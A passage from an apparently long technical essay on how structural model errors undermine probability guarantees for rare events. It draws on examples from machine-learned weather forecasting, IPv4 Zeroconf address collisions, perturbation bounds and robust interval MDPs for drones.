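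*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on cyclones using another proper score, the negative logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gives to the storm's actual position. On 41 storms from 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN scored better than the IFS ensemble for about 90 per cent and GenCast for 78 per cent. FGN's average score was 0.93 lower than the ensemble's, so it typically gave the true position about two and a half times the density. Both learned models still underestimated the strongest winds.

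### Prediction without physical equations

These results do not show that forecasting can do without physics. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) points out that learned models mostly depend on ERA5 and the IFS for their training data and starting states. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by fitting a physical model to observations. ECMWF used no observations directly to train the second version of AIFS ENS, which went live in May 2026, so physical equations shaped everything the network learned from. Each forecast also starts from the IFS's estimate of the atmosphere's state.

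The results show that the better predictor need not be the more realistic model. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new single-forecast AIFS has a much more realistic pattern of rising and sinking air in the tropics than the old one, but that this did not directly improve its scores. A learned model can also reproduce a physical relationship that nobody built into it. FGN's developers trained it to predict each variable at each place separately, yet Chalumeau and colleagues found that its storms combine strong winds with low pressure almost as consistently as storms in ECMWF's estimates of the atmosphere do (a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 for ECMWF's estimates).

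One explanation is that the two kinds of model have different structural errors. The approximate formulas in the IFS can be wrong in the same direction every day, while a network fitted to the weather that followed can learn the combined effect of all the processes without representing any of them correctly. The pooled generator chain also succeeded without representing the battery.

The success of such a model depends on conditions staying similar to those it was fitted to. When ECMWF prepared a major upgrade of the IFS, the starting states changed, and Clare and colleagues report that the first AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 per cent. This happened even though the weather was no different and the new starting states came from an improved system. ECMWF had to train the network further on data from the new IFS, which removed nearly all of the increase in error.

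### Training a model without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how a learned model forecasts conditions more extreme than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers created gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model.

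The full training set was ERA5 for 1979 to 2015. From one copy they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data, which roughly eliminated cyclones of Category 3 and above. From a second copy they removed a random quarter but kept all the strong storms, to check whether any loss of skill came simply from having less data. From a third they removed only the strong storms in the western Pacific, and from a fourth only those in the North Atlantic. They trained 25 networks, five on each set, each from a different random start.

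The researchers tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals, which they treat as Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023. Each training set produced 255 forecasts of Lee, from five networks and 51 starting states. Almost all the forecasts from the full set and the randomly reduced set fell below 970, about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first, then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 for all five days. The other storms followed the same pattern, although a few of the forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms reached 970, only because the calculation had become unstable.

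The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones. If an engineer had used these networks to check that Lee's pressure stays above 970 hectopascals with probability at least 0.99, she would have found no violation in 255 runs and issued a false guarantee.

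The networks whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean did better. They predicted that every storm tested in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from the full training set. Examples from elsewhere can therefore help, but only if they physically resemble the new event. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many low-pressure storms from cooler latitudes, but these form differently and did not help.

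FourCastNet is old by current standards, and Sun and colleagues argued but did not show that other models would behave similarly because they learn in a similar way. Evidence from real extremes partly supports them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the record for a particular place and calendar month. Across all weather, most of the learned models they tested beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast, but on the record-breaking cases the physics-based forecast was more accurate at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

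Selecting cases by their outcome can be unfair, because a forecaster who predicts records every day looks good if checked only on days when records occurred. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases selected because the forecast exceeded the record, whether or not the observation did. The physics-based model still performed better. However, all the learned models in their study issue single forecasts, and probabilistic ones may do better.

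WeatherNext Cyclones is an example of a false model that predicts well. Alet and colleagues trained it on weather data and a separate database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Three days ahead, its wind-speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model. It was also better at predicting rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Forecasters measure this by the share of all cases, whether predicted or observed, that a model predicted correctly. The share was 0.5 for WeatherNext Cyclones, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models.

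The researchers conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extremes. Their conclusion holds for extremes that are rare but on record. Their training data contained many strong cyclones, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed such storms from theirs. The newer result therefore shows that developers can fix a weakness on rare events if suitable data exist, but not that a network can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data.

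### Why a good average is not enough for a guarantee

Average scores are insensitive to rare events partly because dangerous conditions make up little of the data. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in a global climate simulation. A new model could double the errors around cyclones and reduce them by 10 per cent everywhere else. If the old errors were the same size everywhere, the new average error would be 0.995 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 2 ≈ 0.906 times the old one, so the new model would appear more than 9 per cent better.

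Even when people score only the rare event, the Brier score barely changes when a small probability is several times too low. For a first attempt, the generator's chain gave a wreck a probability of 0.0011, when the true chance with a weak battery was 0.01. By the formula above, this error adds (0.01 − 0.0011)², or about 0.00008, to an expected score of 0.0099. A ninefold underestimate therefore makes the score less than 1 per cent worse. The logarithmic score would be about 23 per cent worse, but detecting the difference still requires enough wrecks in the data.

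A safety guarantee is usually about rare, extreme events. Good average scores are reasonable evidence for a guarantee that next-day temperature forecasts will be within three degrees nine times out of ten. But to guarantee that a sea wall will hold, an engineer needs to know how well the model predicts the strongest storms, including ones stronger than any on record, and she may have very few cases to score.

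### A nearly correct model of a fish pond

Chaotic systems raise a further problem, because in them a tiny structural error can spoil predictions of quite ordinary events. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with an apprentice who predicts the number of fish in a pond. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the maximum the pond can hold. The apprentice calculates next week's density with a well-known equation, the logistic map:

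next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true density follows a slightly different rule:

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

In any one week, the two results never differ by more than 0.005. The error is structural, since no number in place of the 4 would turn the first equation into the second. Starting from a density of 0.3, the two equations give:

| Week | Apprentice's model | True density |
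|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |

Small differences, whether from measurement errors or from the error in the equation, roughly double each week on average. Forecasters normally deal with measurement errors by running an ensemble. Suppose the apprentice knows the starting density to within 0.0001 and runs an ensemble of starting points in that range. His model gives a density between about 0.42 and 0.48 in week eight, while the true equation gives one between about 0.32 and 0.37 from the same starting points. The ranges do not overlap, so his model assigns zero probability to every density that can actually occur that week.

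Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2,048 random starting situations, each with an ensemble of 1,024 points. After eight weeks, the model's probabilities roughly matched the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the two distributions were about as far apart as in an example where they did not overlap. In the example they followed for longer, the model was most misleading when its forecasts were no longer right but still precise. By weeks 16 and 32, the two distributions had spread out and looked alike again.

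Even at four weeks, where the forecasts look good, their errors are large enough to be expensive. In a second experiment, the apprentice opens a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead. He divides the possible densities into 32 equal intervals and pays winning bets £1 divided by his model's probability for the interval, per £1 staked, so an interval with a probability of 0.01 pays £100. Nine gamblers, who know nothing that the apprentice doesn't, arrive with £1,000 each. One always bets a tenth of his money on intervals with probabilities between 1/2 and 1, another does the same for those between 1/4 and 1/2, and the rest follow the same pattern at lower probabilities.

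After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money and two had lost everything. In 2,048 repetitions with different starting situations, a casino with £1 million usually went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40. This happens because a £1 bet returns, on average, £1 times the true probability divided by the model's. If the model gives 0.01 to an interval whose true probability is 0.05, the average return is £5. When the model's probability is too high, the casino can win at most the stake.

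The apprentice can protect himself by never assigning an event a probability below some minimum. Only two gamblers still made money with a minimum of 0.05, one with 0.1, and none with 0.2. This resembles the worst-case reasoning behind interval models, but someone who never uses a probability below 0.2 cannot guarantee that a failure has a probability as low as one in a million, or even one in ten.

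### Whether the pond is typical

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real forecasts. Frigg and colleagues appeal to the theory of structural stability, in which a system is stable, roughly, if a small change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have shown that systems with many variables often lack this stability, so Frigg and colleagues want anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model to argue that the model is stable. They admit that they know of no rigorous proof that instability makes the probabilities diverge as they do in the pond example.

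The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have replied in a series of papers that neither the theorems nor the example supports a general warning. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Navas, Nabergall and Winsberg (2017) accept that in some systems a model's errors seem to destroy its forecasting skill faster than ordinary chaos would, and ask how common such systems are. The title refers to the "hawkmoth effect", the damage from small structural errors, named by analogy with the butterfly effect. One pair of equations cannot show how common these systems are. Neither can the theorems, because structural stability concerns behaviour over unlimited time, and a system can lack it while a slightly wrong model still predicts well for the ten days a forecaster cares about. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticism and restate their claim as a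 conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error limits in principle how well it can produce probabilities fit for decisions.

The pond example also depends on the equation's error being much larger than the measurement error. The equation is off by up to 0.005 in a week, 50 times the measurement error of 0.0001. If the measurement error were also 0.005, both forecasts would cover most of the possible densities by week eight, and the apprentice would have an uninformative forecast instead of a misleading one.

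People can check weather forecasts against what happens. If an ensemble is well calibrated, the spread of its forecasts should on average match the size of its errors. Alet and colleagues found that the two nearly matched for cyclone tracks, both in their own model and in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, at most lead times up to 15 days. The match was generally poor for cyclone intensity, though better in their model. Structural error has therefore not ruined probability forecasts of where cyclones go, although the theorems allow that it could.

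Such checks require many forecasts of the same kind with known outcomes. Frigg and colleagues also worried about British climate projections from 2009, which gave probabilities for quantities such as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. Meteorologists cannot score those probabilities soon enough for the scores to be useful, so anyone relying on the projections needs another reason to think the model's errors stay small.

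## Address assignment in home networks: how an independence assumption changes a rare-event probability

Network engineers often want the probability of a failure so rare that they will never observe enough cases, so they have to calculate it from a model and can't check it against outcomes as weather forecasters can. One example comes from IPv4 Zeroconf, a set of rules that printers, televisions and other devices use to give themselves network addresses without a central server.

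A new device picks one of 65,024 reserved addresses at random and broadcasts a probe, a message asking whether another device is using that address. If one is, it replies, and the new device picks again at random. Because messages can be lost, the new device sends n probes and waits r seconds after each. If it receives no reply, it keeps the address. The 2002 draft standard set n to four and r to two seconds for unreliable networks or 0.2 seconds for reliable ones.

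Two devices end up with the same address if the address was already in use and all n probes went unanswered. Such a collision can force a device to drop its active connections.

### The collision probability

Bohnenkamp, van der Stok and colleagues, in *Cost-Optimization of the IPv4 Zeroconf Protocol* (2003), describe the process with a Markov chain. It has a starting state, one state for each probe sent to an address that is already in use, and two final states, "ok" and "error". They assume that m devices are already on the network and that no others join or leave in the meantime. The chance q that a random address is in use is then m/65,024. Write L for the chance that all n probes to such an address go unanswered, and x for the probability of a collision. Then:

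x = q · (L + (1 − L) · x)

With probability q the address is in use. The newcomer then either gets no reply, which means a collision, or gets one and is back at the start. Solving for x gives

x = qL / (1 − q(1 − L))

With 1,000 devices on the network, q is about 0.0154. Suppose 1 per cent of probes to an address in use go unanswered. If these losses are independent, L is 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸, and x is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly one in 6.4 billion. The chain therefore meets a requirement that the probability of a collision be at most one in a billion.

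The assumption that losses are independent affects only the value of L. Bohnenkamp and his co-authors write that "usually this assumption is not justified", because the cause of an error may persist, making a packet more likely to be lost if the previous one was. Radio interference can last for several seconds, and a device that is too busy to answer one probe may be too busy to answer all four.

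### Losses that come in bursts

Suppose that the average loss rate is still 1 per cent, but that after one loss the next probe also goes unanswered half the time. (The figure of one half is invented.) The first probe goes unanswered with probability 0.01 and each of the other three with probability 0.5, so

L = 0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125

and the collision probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 50,000. This is 125,000 times the independent figure, and the requirement fails. (The formula treats each new address as a fresh start. In fact a newcomer that has just received a reply is a little less likely to lose its next probe, which lowers the result by less than 1 per cent.)

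Much weaker dependence also matters:

| Chance that a loss follows a loss | L | Collision probability | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00125 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 125,000 |

An engineer who measures only the loss rate will find 1 per cent in every row, so she cannot tell whether losses are independent or come in bursts. To reproduce the bottom row with independent losses, she would have to set the loss rate at 19 per cent, which her measurements would contradict. An interval model would cover the bursts only if its range of loss probabilities for the later probes reached 0.5.

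The independent model remains very good for other purposes, such as predicting the average time a newcomer needs to settle on an address. With a two-second wait per probe, that average is 8.03 seconds with or without bursts, and the two values differ by less than a tenth of a millisecond. Nearly all of that time goes into sending four probes to an unused address, where losses make no difference.

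Even for collisions, the size of the error matters only to some users. In a home with 20 devices, the collision probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹² with independent losses and 4 × 10⁻⁷ with bursts, and the owner can ignore both. A manufacturer whose customers connect 100 million devices to such homes should expect no collisions if losses are independent and about 38 if they come in bursts.

Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily remove this error. PRISM's *IPv4 Zeroconf Protocol* describes a larger model that includes message delays, storage for waiting messages and devices that defend their addresses. One version has more than 300,000 states. Yet each message is still lost independently, with a fixed probability that the developers set at 0.1 or 0.001. To represent bursts of lost messages, they would need another variable recording whether the last message got through.

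The smaller chain is easier to correct because its state for the third probe can be reached only if the first two went unanswered. A verifier can therefore keep all the states and replace 0.01 with 0.5 for every probe after the first. The simulated die could be repaired in a similar way because its states happened to record the last flip.

### How many probes to send

The independence assumption also affects the design of the protocol. Each extra probe makes a collision a hundred times less likely if losses are independent at 1 per cent, but only halves the probability with the bursts above. With bursts, the newcomer would need 21 probes, which take 42 seconds, to get back to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Longer gaps between probes might work better, since they would give a disturbance time to pass.

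To find the best trade-off between waiting and the risk of a collision, Bohnenkamp and colleagues assign a penalty of one unit to each second of waiting, a further penalty to each probe, and a large penalty E to a collision. They consider a network with 1,000 devices and a loss rate of 10⁻⁵, which they regard as pessimistic, and set the penalty per probe at 3.5. For the draft's four probes and two-second waits to give the lowest expected penalty, E must then be 5 × 10²⁰, which is equivalent to waiting for more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

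The independence assumption partly explains this absurdly high collision penalty. If half of all losses repeat, and the waits and the charge per probe stay the same, a fourth probe becomes worthwhile at a penalty of about 280 million units, and a fifth at about 560 million, equivalent to 9 and 18 years of waiting. These penalties are still high for a broken connection, but they make the designers' caution look much less excessive.

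The model can also lead a designer to send too few probes. For a very reliable network, with a loss rate of 10⁻¹² and a delay of a millisecond, Bohnenkamp and colleagues find that it is best to send two probes and wait 1.75 seconds after each. The newcomer then waits 3.5 seconds instead of eight, and the calculated collision probability is about 4 × 10⁻²². If half of all lost probes are followed by another loss, the probability is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, roughly 20 million times higher. The advice may well be sound, because even the higher probability is tiny, but the lower figure should not be quoted as a guarantee.

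### Condition numbers

Engineers have better tools for handling errors in a model's probabilities than errors in its structure. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) computes a condition number κ, which measures how sensitive a verified probability is to small changes in the model's transition probabilities. Let Δ be the sum of the absolute differences between the assumed and actual probabilities at some step. If Δ is small, the verified probability is off by at most about κΔ.

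They test the method on Zeroconf with four probes, a q of 0.2 and a reply probability of 0.750 for each probe. If p is the chance that a probe goes unanswered, the collision probability is

0.2p⁴ / (0.8 + 0.2p⁴)

which is 0.000976 when p is 0.25. The chance of avoiding a collision is therefore 0.999024. The slope of the formula at this point is 0.0156. A change in p changes the reply probability by the same amount in the other direction, so Δ is twice the change in p, and κ is half the slope, or 0.0078.

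When Su and Rosenblum lower the reply probability to 0.747, Δ is 0.006 and the chance of avoiding a collision falls by 0.000048, close to the predicted 0.000047. They warn that the change may exceed the prediction at larger distances because the slope changes. At a reply probability of 0.65, for example, the collision probability rises by 0.0028, but the predicted rise, κΔ, is only 0.0016.

These condition numbers are absolute, and Su and Rosenblum leave relative ones to future work. The difference matters for rare events. When the loss probability rises by just over 1 per cent, the resulting fall of 0.000048 is negligible beside 0.999, but collisions become 5 per cent more likely. The relative error grows about fourfold because L is the fourth power of p.

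Condition numbers can also mislead when the form of a model is wrong. In the network with 1,000 devices and 1 per cent losses, bursts raise the loss probability by 0.49 for each of the last three probes. If we treat these increases as small errors in the numbers and multiply them by the slopes of the independent model, we predict that the collision probability will rise by about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. The actual rise is about 850 times as large. The slopes are so low because each is calculated as if the other losses were still rare.

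### A bound on every event

There is also a rigorous bound that covers changes of any size. It uses the total variation distance, the measure applied earlier to the simulated die. Suppose that, from any given state, the model's distribution for the next state is within a distance e of the true one. Then for any event that depends only on the first T steps, the two probabilities differ by at most

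1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

The proof runs the model and the real process side by side with shared random numbers, a technique called coupling. Suppose the model gives a single probe a 0.01 probability of being lost, when the true probability is 0.03. A single random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines both outcomes. The probe is lost in the model if the number is below 0.01, and in the real process if it is below 0.03. The outcomes differ only if the number falls between 0.01 and 0.03, which has probability 0.02. This is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For any two distributions, a similar construction makes the outcomes agree with probability one minus the distance.

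If both processes start in the same state, they still agree after one step with probability at least 1 − e. The same bound applies to each later step as long as they still agree, so they agree for all T steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. When the two paths are identical, the event happens in both or in neither. Its probabilities under the two processes therefore differ by at most the probability that the paths differ, which is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ and so never more than T times e.

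Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general version of this bound, which allows the two models to have different states, and use it to simplify a model of rain at a holiday resort. Humidity in their model can take any value between 0 and 1, so they divide the range into 1,000 slices to obtain a finite chain. The chain gives a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days in the next three, and the bound guarantees that this is within 0.003 of the exact probability in the original model, which is 0.365845.

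An error of 0.003 is harmless for a travel agent, but an additive bound of this kind gives almost no information about a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A collision at the first address takes five steps: the choice of address and four lost probes. If an engineer knew every transition probability to within 0.0001, the bound would allow a true collision probability anywhere between zero and 0.0005, about three million times the calculated value. To bring the bound down to 10⁻¹⁰, she would need to know each probability to within 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Measuring a 1 per cent loss rate that precisely would take around 2.5 × 10¹⁹ probes.

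A loose bound is only part of the trouble. Over everything that can happen at the first address, the exact total variation distance between the independent model and the one with bursts is only about 0.000075, because the address is usually free and, when it is not, the first probe usually gets an answer. Bian and Abate show that if someone picks one of two models by a fair coin toss and shows an observer a single run, her best guess is right with probability one half plus half the distance. Here that is about 0.50004, barely better than chance, yet collisions are 125,000 times more likely in one model than in the other.

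A model whose probabilities have small additive errors is often good enough for estimating averages. *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) proves that, under mild assumptions, the lowest achievable average cost of controlling a system approaches its true value as the model's transition probabilities approach the true ones in total variation. This result helps less when a rare outcome has a very large cost. If a collision costs 5 × 10²⁰, a total variation distance of 0.000075 could still change the average cost by nearly 4 × 10¹⁶.

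### Transitions missing from the model

Bian and Abate also show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one chain can never fail and the other fails with probability e at each step, so their failure probabilities after T steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ. If the chains run forever, the second is certain to fail for any e > 0.

The example depends on a transition that exists in only one of the chains. In *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, Chatterjee (2011) proves that if two models allow the same transitions, their results converge as their transition probabilities do. This holds for a broad class of requirements, including ones about what happens over unlimited time. Otherwise, the results can differ by 1 even as the transition probabilities converge. Chatterjee argues that designers often know which transitions are possible and have to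 estimate only how likely they are.

Some conclusions depend only on knowing which transitions are possible. Model checkers save time by merging states that behave identically, but a slight change in one probability can make two such states differ. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) identifies the states that stay equivalent whatever the transition probabilities are, provided that no new transitions appear. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues also prove that any equivalence that holds under all sufficiently small changes holds under large ones. A verifier can therefore merge these states safely without knowing the probabilities, though a transition missing from the model could still invalidate the result.

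Bursts of losses add no transitions to the Zeroconf chain, so Chatterjee's theorem applies. But the theorem only guarantees that small enough changes have small effects, and raising a loss probability from 0.01 to 0.5 is not a small change.

### Bounds on the relative error

For a rare event, it is more useful to know by what factor the probability could be wrong. Comparing real and modelled transition probabilities by their ratios, instead of their differences, gives a simple bound on this factor. If no transition is more than c times as likely in reality as in the model, then no path of T steps is more than cᵀ times as likely, and neither is any event made up of such paths. If the true probability of each loss is at most 10 per cent higher than the modelled one, four losses in a row are at most 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, times as likely as calculated. With bursts, each of the three losses after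 the first is 50 times as likely as in the independent model, so four in a row are 50³, or 125,000, times as likely, which is the factor found above.

This bound assumes that the worst ratio could occur at every step, so for long runs it soon becomes too large to be useful. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, replace the worst case with an average. Let P be the event's probability in the model and Q its real probability. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its real probability divided by its probability in the model. One of their results is equivalent to

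Q ≤ P^(1 − 1/α) · M(α)^(1/α)

where α is any number above 1 and M(α) is the average, over the model's outcomes, of the likelihood ratio raised to the power α. With α = 2, the right-hand side is the square root of P times M(2).

In the model, the probability P of a collision at the first address is 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. With bursts, M(2) is about 3.4, and the formula gives an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The bound also holds for every other event with the same probability in the model, so an engineer does not need a new calculation for each kind of failure.

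The method builds on *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence*, a 2013 paper (*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence*, 2013).

Relative entropy, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the real process, is a simpler measure that gives tight bounds for probabilities that are not small. Rare events need the higher powers in M(α), which give more weight to outcomes that the model makes far too unlikely. Dupuis and his co-authors show that a standard bound on sensitivity to a parameter is too loose for rare events for the same reason, since it grows like 1/√P. For a collision at the first address, this bound is about 100,000, while the true relative sensitivity to the loss probability is 400.

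Relative bounds can also show which numbers should be measured most carefully. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) gives such bounds for the long-run share of time a chain spends in each state, which is often extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and insensitive to others. The difference in sensitivity is milder in Zeroconf. If q is 10 per cent too low, the collision probability is also about 10 per cent too low, but the same relative error in the loss probability makes it about a third too low.

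To use any of these bounds, an engineer must know roughly how far the real process departs from the model, which is hard to learn for rare events. In the example with bursts, about 99 per cent of the amount by which M(2) exceeds 1 comes from the outcome in which all four probes go unanswered, so she needs evidence about that outcome. If half of all losses repeat, it occurs about once in 800 sequences of four probes to an address in use, and she would very probably see it in a test of 3,000 sequences. But to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that L is no more than 10⁻⁸, she would need about 300 million sequences without any such failure, which would take 76 years at eight seconds each.

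## Drone flight and camera perception: verifying with models learned from data

Engineers who don't know a model's exact probabilities can verify a set of models instead. If every model in the set meets a requirement, and the real system behaves like one of them, then the real system meets it too, even if nobody knows which model is right. This approach is the main technical response to model error in probabilistic verification. Researchers have tried it on drones of uncertain weight and on cars that brake when a neural network detects an obstacle.

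### Nature picks the worst model

A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of the exact ones in an ordinary MDP. In the most common kind, the interval MDP, each transition has a lower and an upper bound. Verifiers treat the uncertainty as a game in which the agent picks an action, and then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the probabilities within the bounds that are worst for the agent. The success probability the agent can secure against nature is the minimum it is guaranteed in every model in the set.

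Suppose a drone hovering over its landing pad can descend fast or slowly, with these invented probabilities:

| | Lands | Drifts off course | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast descent, best estimate | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Fast descent, range | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Slow descent, best estimate | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Slow descent, range | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.24 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

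A drone that drifts off course can try again. Suppose its chance of eventually landing after drifting is currently estimated at 0.7. On the best estimates, a fast descent leads to a safe landing with probability 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.7 = 0.949, and a slow one with probability 0.933, so an ordinary model checker would select the fast descent.

Robust value iteration adds a step in which nature chooses. Suilen and colleagues describe a quick way to find its worst choice. For the fast descent, start with every outcome at its lower bound. The bounds add up to 0.83, which leaves 0.17 to distribute. Nature gives as much as it can to the worst outcome, so the probability of a crash rises from 0.01 to its limit of 0.08. The remaining 0.10 goes to the next worst outcome, drifting off course, which rises to 0.12. Landing stays at 0.80. The value of a fast descent is then

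0.80 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.884

For the slow descent, the same procedure gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.235 and 0.015 and a value of 0.9145. This value is the larger one, so the agent descends slowly, the opposite of the earlier recommendation. The program repeats this step for every state until the values converge.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the method to several agents that act at the same time, such as aircraft sharing an airspace. When two agents have opposite aims, nature chooses the uncertain probabilities to favor one agent over the other.

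### From samples to ranges

The ranges usually come from data. An engineer runs the system n times from some state and records how often each outcome follows. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability:

P(error greater than t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

With 1,000 samples and 99 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.01, so t is √(ln 200 / 2000), or about 0.051. If the system failed in 10 of the 1,000 runs, the observed failure rate is 0.01 and the range runs from 0 to about 0.061. The confidence level means that this procedure gives a range containing the true probability at least 99 per cent of the time.

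Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval wide enough for any true probability, including those near one half, where frequencies vary most, so the interval is wider than necessary for rare events. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count and runs from about 0.004 to 0.021 for the same data.

The difference matters when a range applies to many steps. Suppose a mission succeeds only if the system gets through 50 steps without a failure. With a failure rate of 0.01 per step, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time. But the guarantee must hold even if the rate is at its upper bound at every step. The guaranteed success probability is therefore about 34 per cent with the Clopper–Pearson interval and 4 per cent with Hoeffding's. All three figures are correct lower bounds if the true rate is 0.01, but 4 per cent is too low for almost any practical use.

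A realistic model also has many transitions, and every range has to be right at once. With 1,000 separate ranges at 99 per cent confidence, about ten could be wrong. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among them. For an overall confidence of 99 per cent, each of the 1,000 ranges gets an error probability of 0.00001, which widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.051 to 0.078. With a million ranges the margin is 0.098. The margin grows slowly with the number of ranges, but these figures assume 1,000 samples for every state and action. If the data contain no samples for some action, its outcomes get the range from 0 to 1, and the worst-case analysis can assign them any probabilities.

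### Linked probabilities

In the landing example, nature chose the probabilities for the fast and slow descents separately. A model is called rectangular if nature can do this for every state and action. This keeps the calculation fast, but it also lets nature combine probabilities that could never occur together. For example, nature could choose probabilities that fit a heavy drone in one state and a light one in the next, even though it is the same drone. Similarly, the flipper who varied the coin's same-side bias between flips could distort the simulated die more than any fixed bias in the same range.

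Verifiers could forbid such combinations, but Suilen and colleagues note that evaluating even a single policy is then NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on all large models. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) found a compromise in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. In one of their test cases, a Mars rover collects samples and returns home while a controller communicates with it through unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through depends in a known way on the rover's position, and on channel reliabilities that are unknown but the same everywhere. The smallest version has about a million transitions, but only six unknown numbers determine all their probabilities.

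Schnitzer and colleagues first compute a standard range for each probability. Each range rules out some combinations of the six numbers. They then find the lowest and highest value of each probability that the remaining combinations allow, and let the probabilities vary independently within these narrower ranges. From 100,000 simulated journeys, at 99.9 per cent confidence, the standard ranges showed only that the best policy succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.797, while the narrower ranges put it between 0.488 and 0.515. The improvement came entirely from assuming how the probabilities are linked, so it is justified only if that assumption is correct.

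### A drone of uncertain weight

A drone's flight depends on its fixed mass and on the changing wind. Weather data can supply probabilities for the wind. If an engineer knows only that the mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms, she has no basis for calling one value more probable than another. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Badings, Romao and colleagues designed controllers that use probabilities for the wind and allow for any mass in the range.

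The method divides the drone's possible positions and speeds into regions, which become the states of an interval MDP. An action means aiming for a particular region, assuming the drone's mass is 1 kilogram. For each sampled gust, the program calculates a box that contains every position and speed the drone could reach with any allowed mass. The number of boxes wholly inside a region gives the lower bound on the probability of ending up there, and the number that at least touch the region gives the upper bound.

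Suppose that 12,000 of 20,000 boxes lie inside a region and 15,000 touch it. The probability is then between roughly 0.60 and 0.75, with a statistical margin of about 0.01 at the upper end, at 99 per cent confidence. More samples would reduce this margin, but narrowing the gap between 0.60 and 0.75 requires other information, such as the drone's measured weight.

In the main experiment, the drone moved along a line and had to pass position 8 within 12 time steps while keeping its speed below 10. Badings and colleagues used 480 regions and 20,000 samples, and made the wind almost zero so that only the mass would matter. They compared their controllers with ones designed by the same method for a drone of exactly 1 kilogram. Each controller came with a guaranteed minimum probability of success for each starting point. They simulated the controllers with various true masses and checked whether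 the success rate met that minimum.

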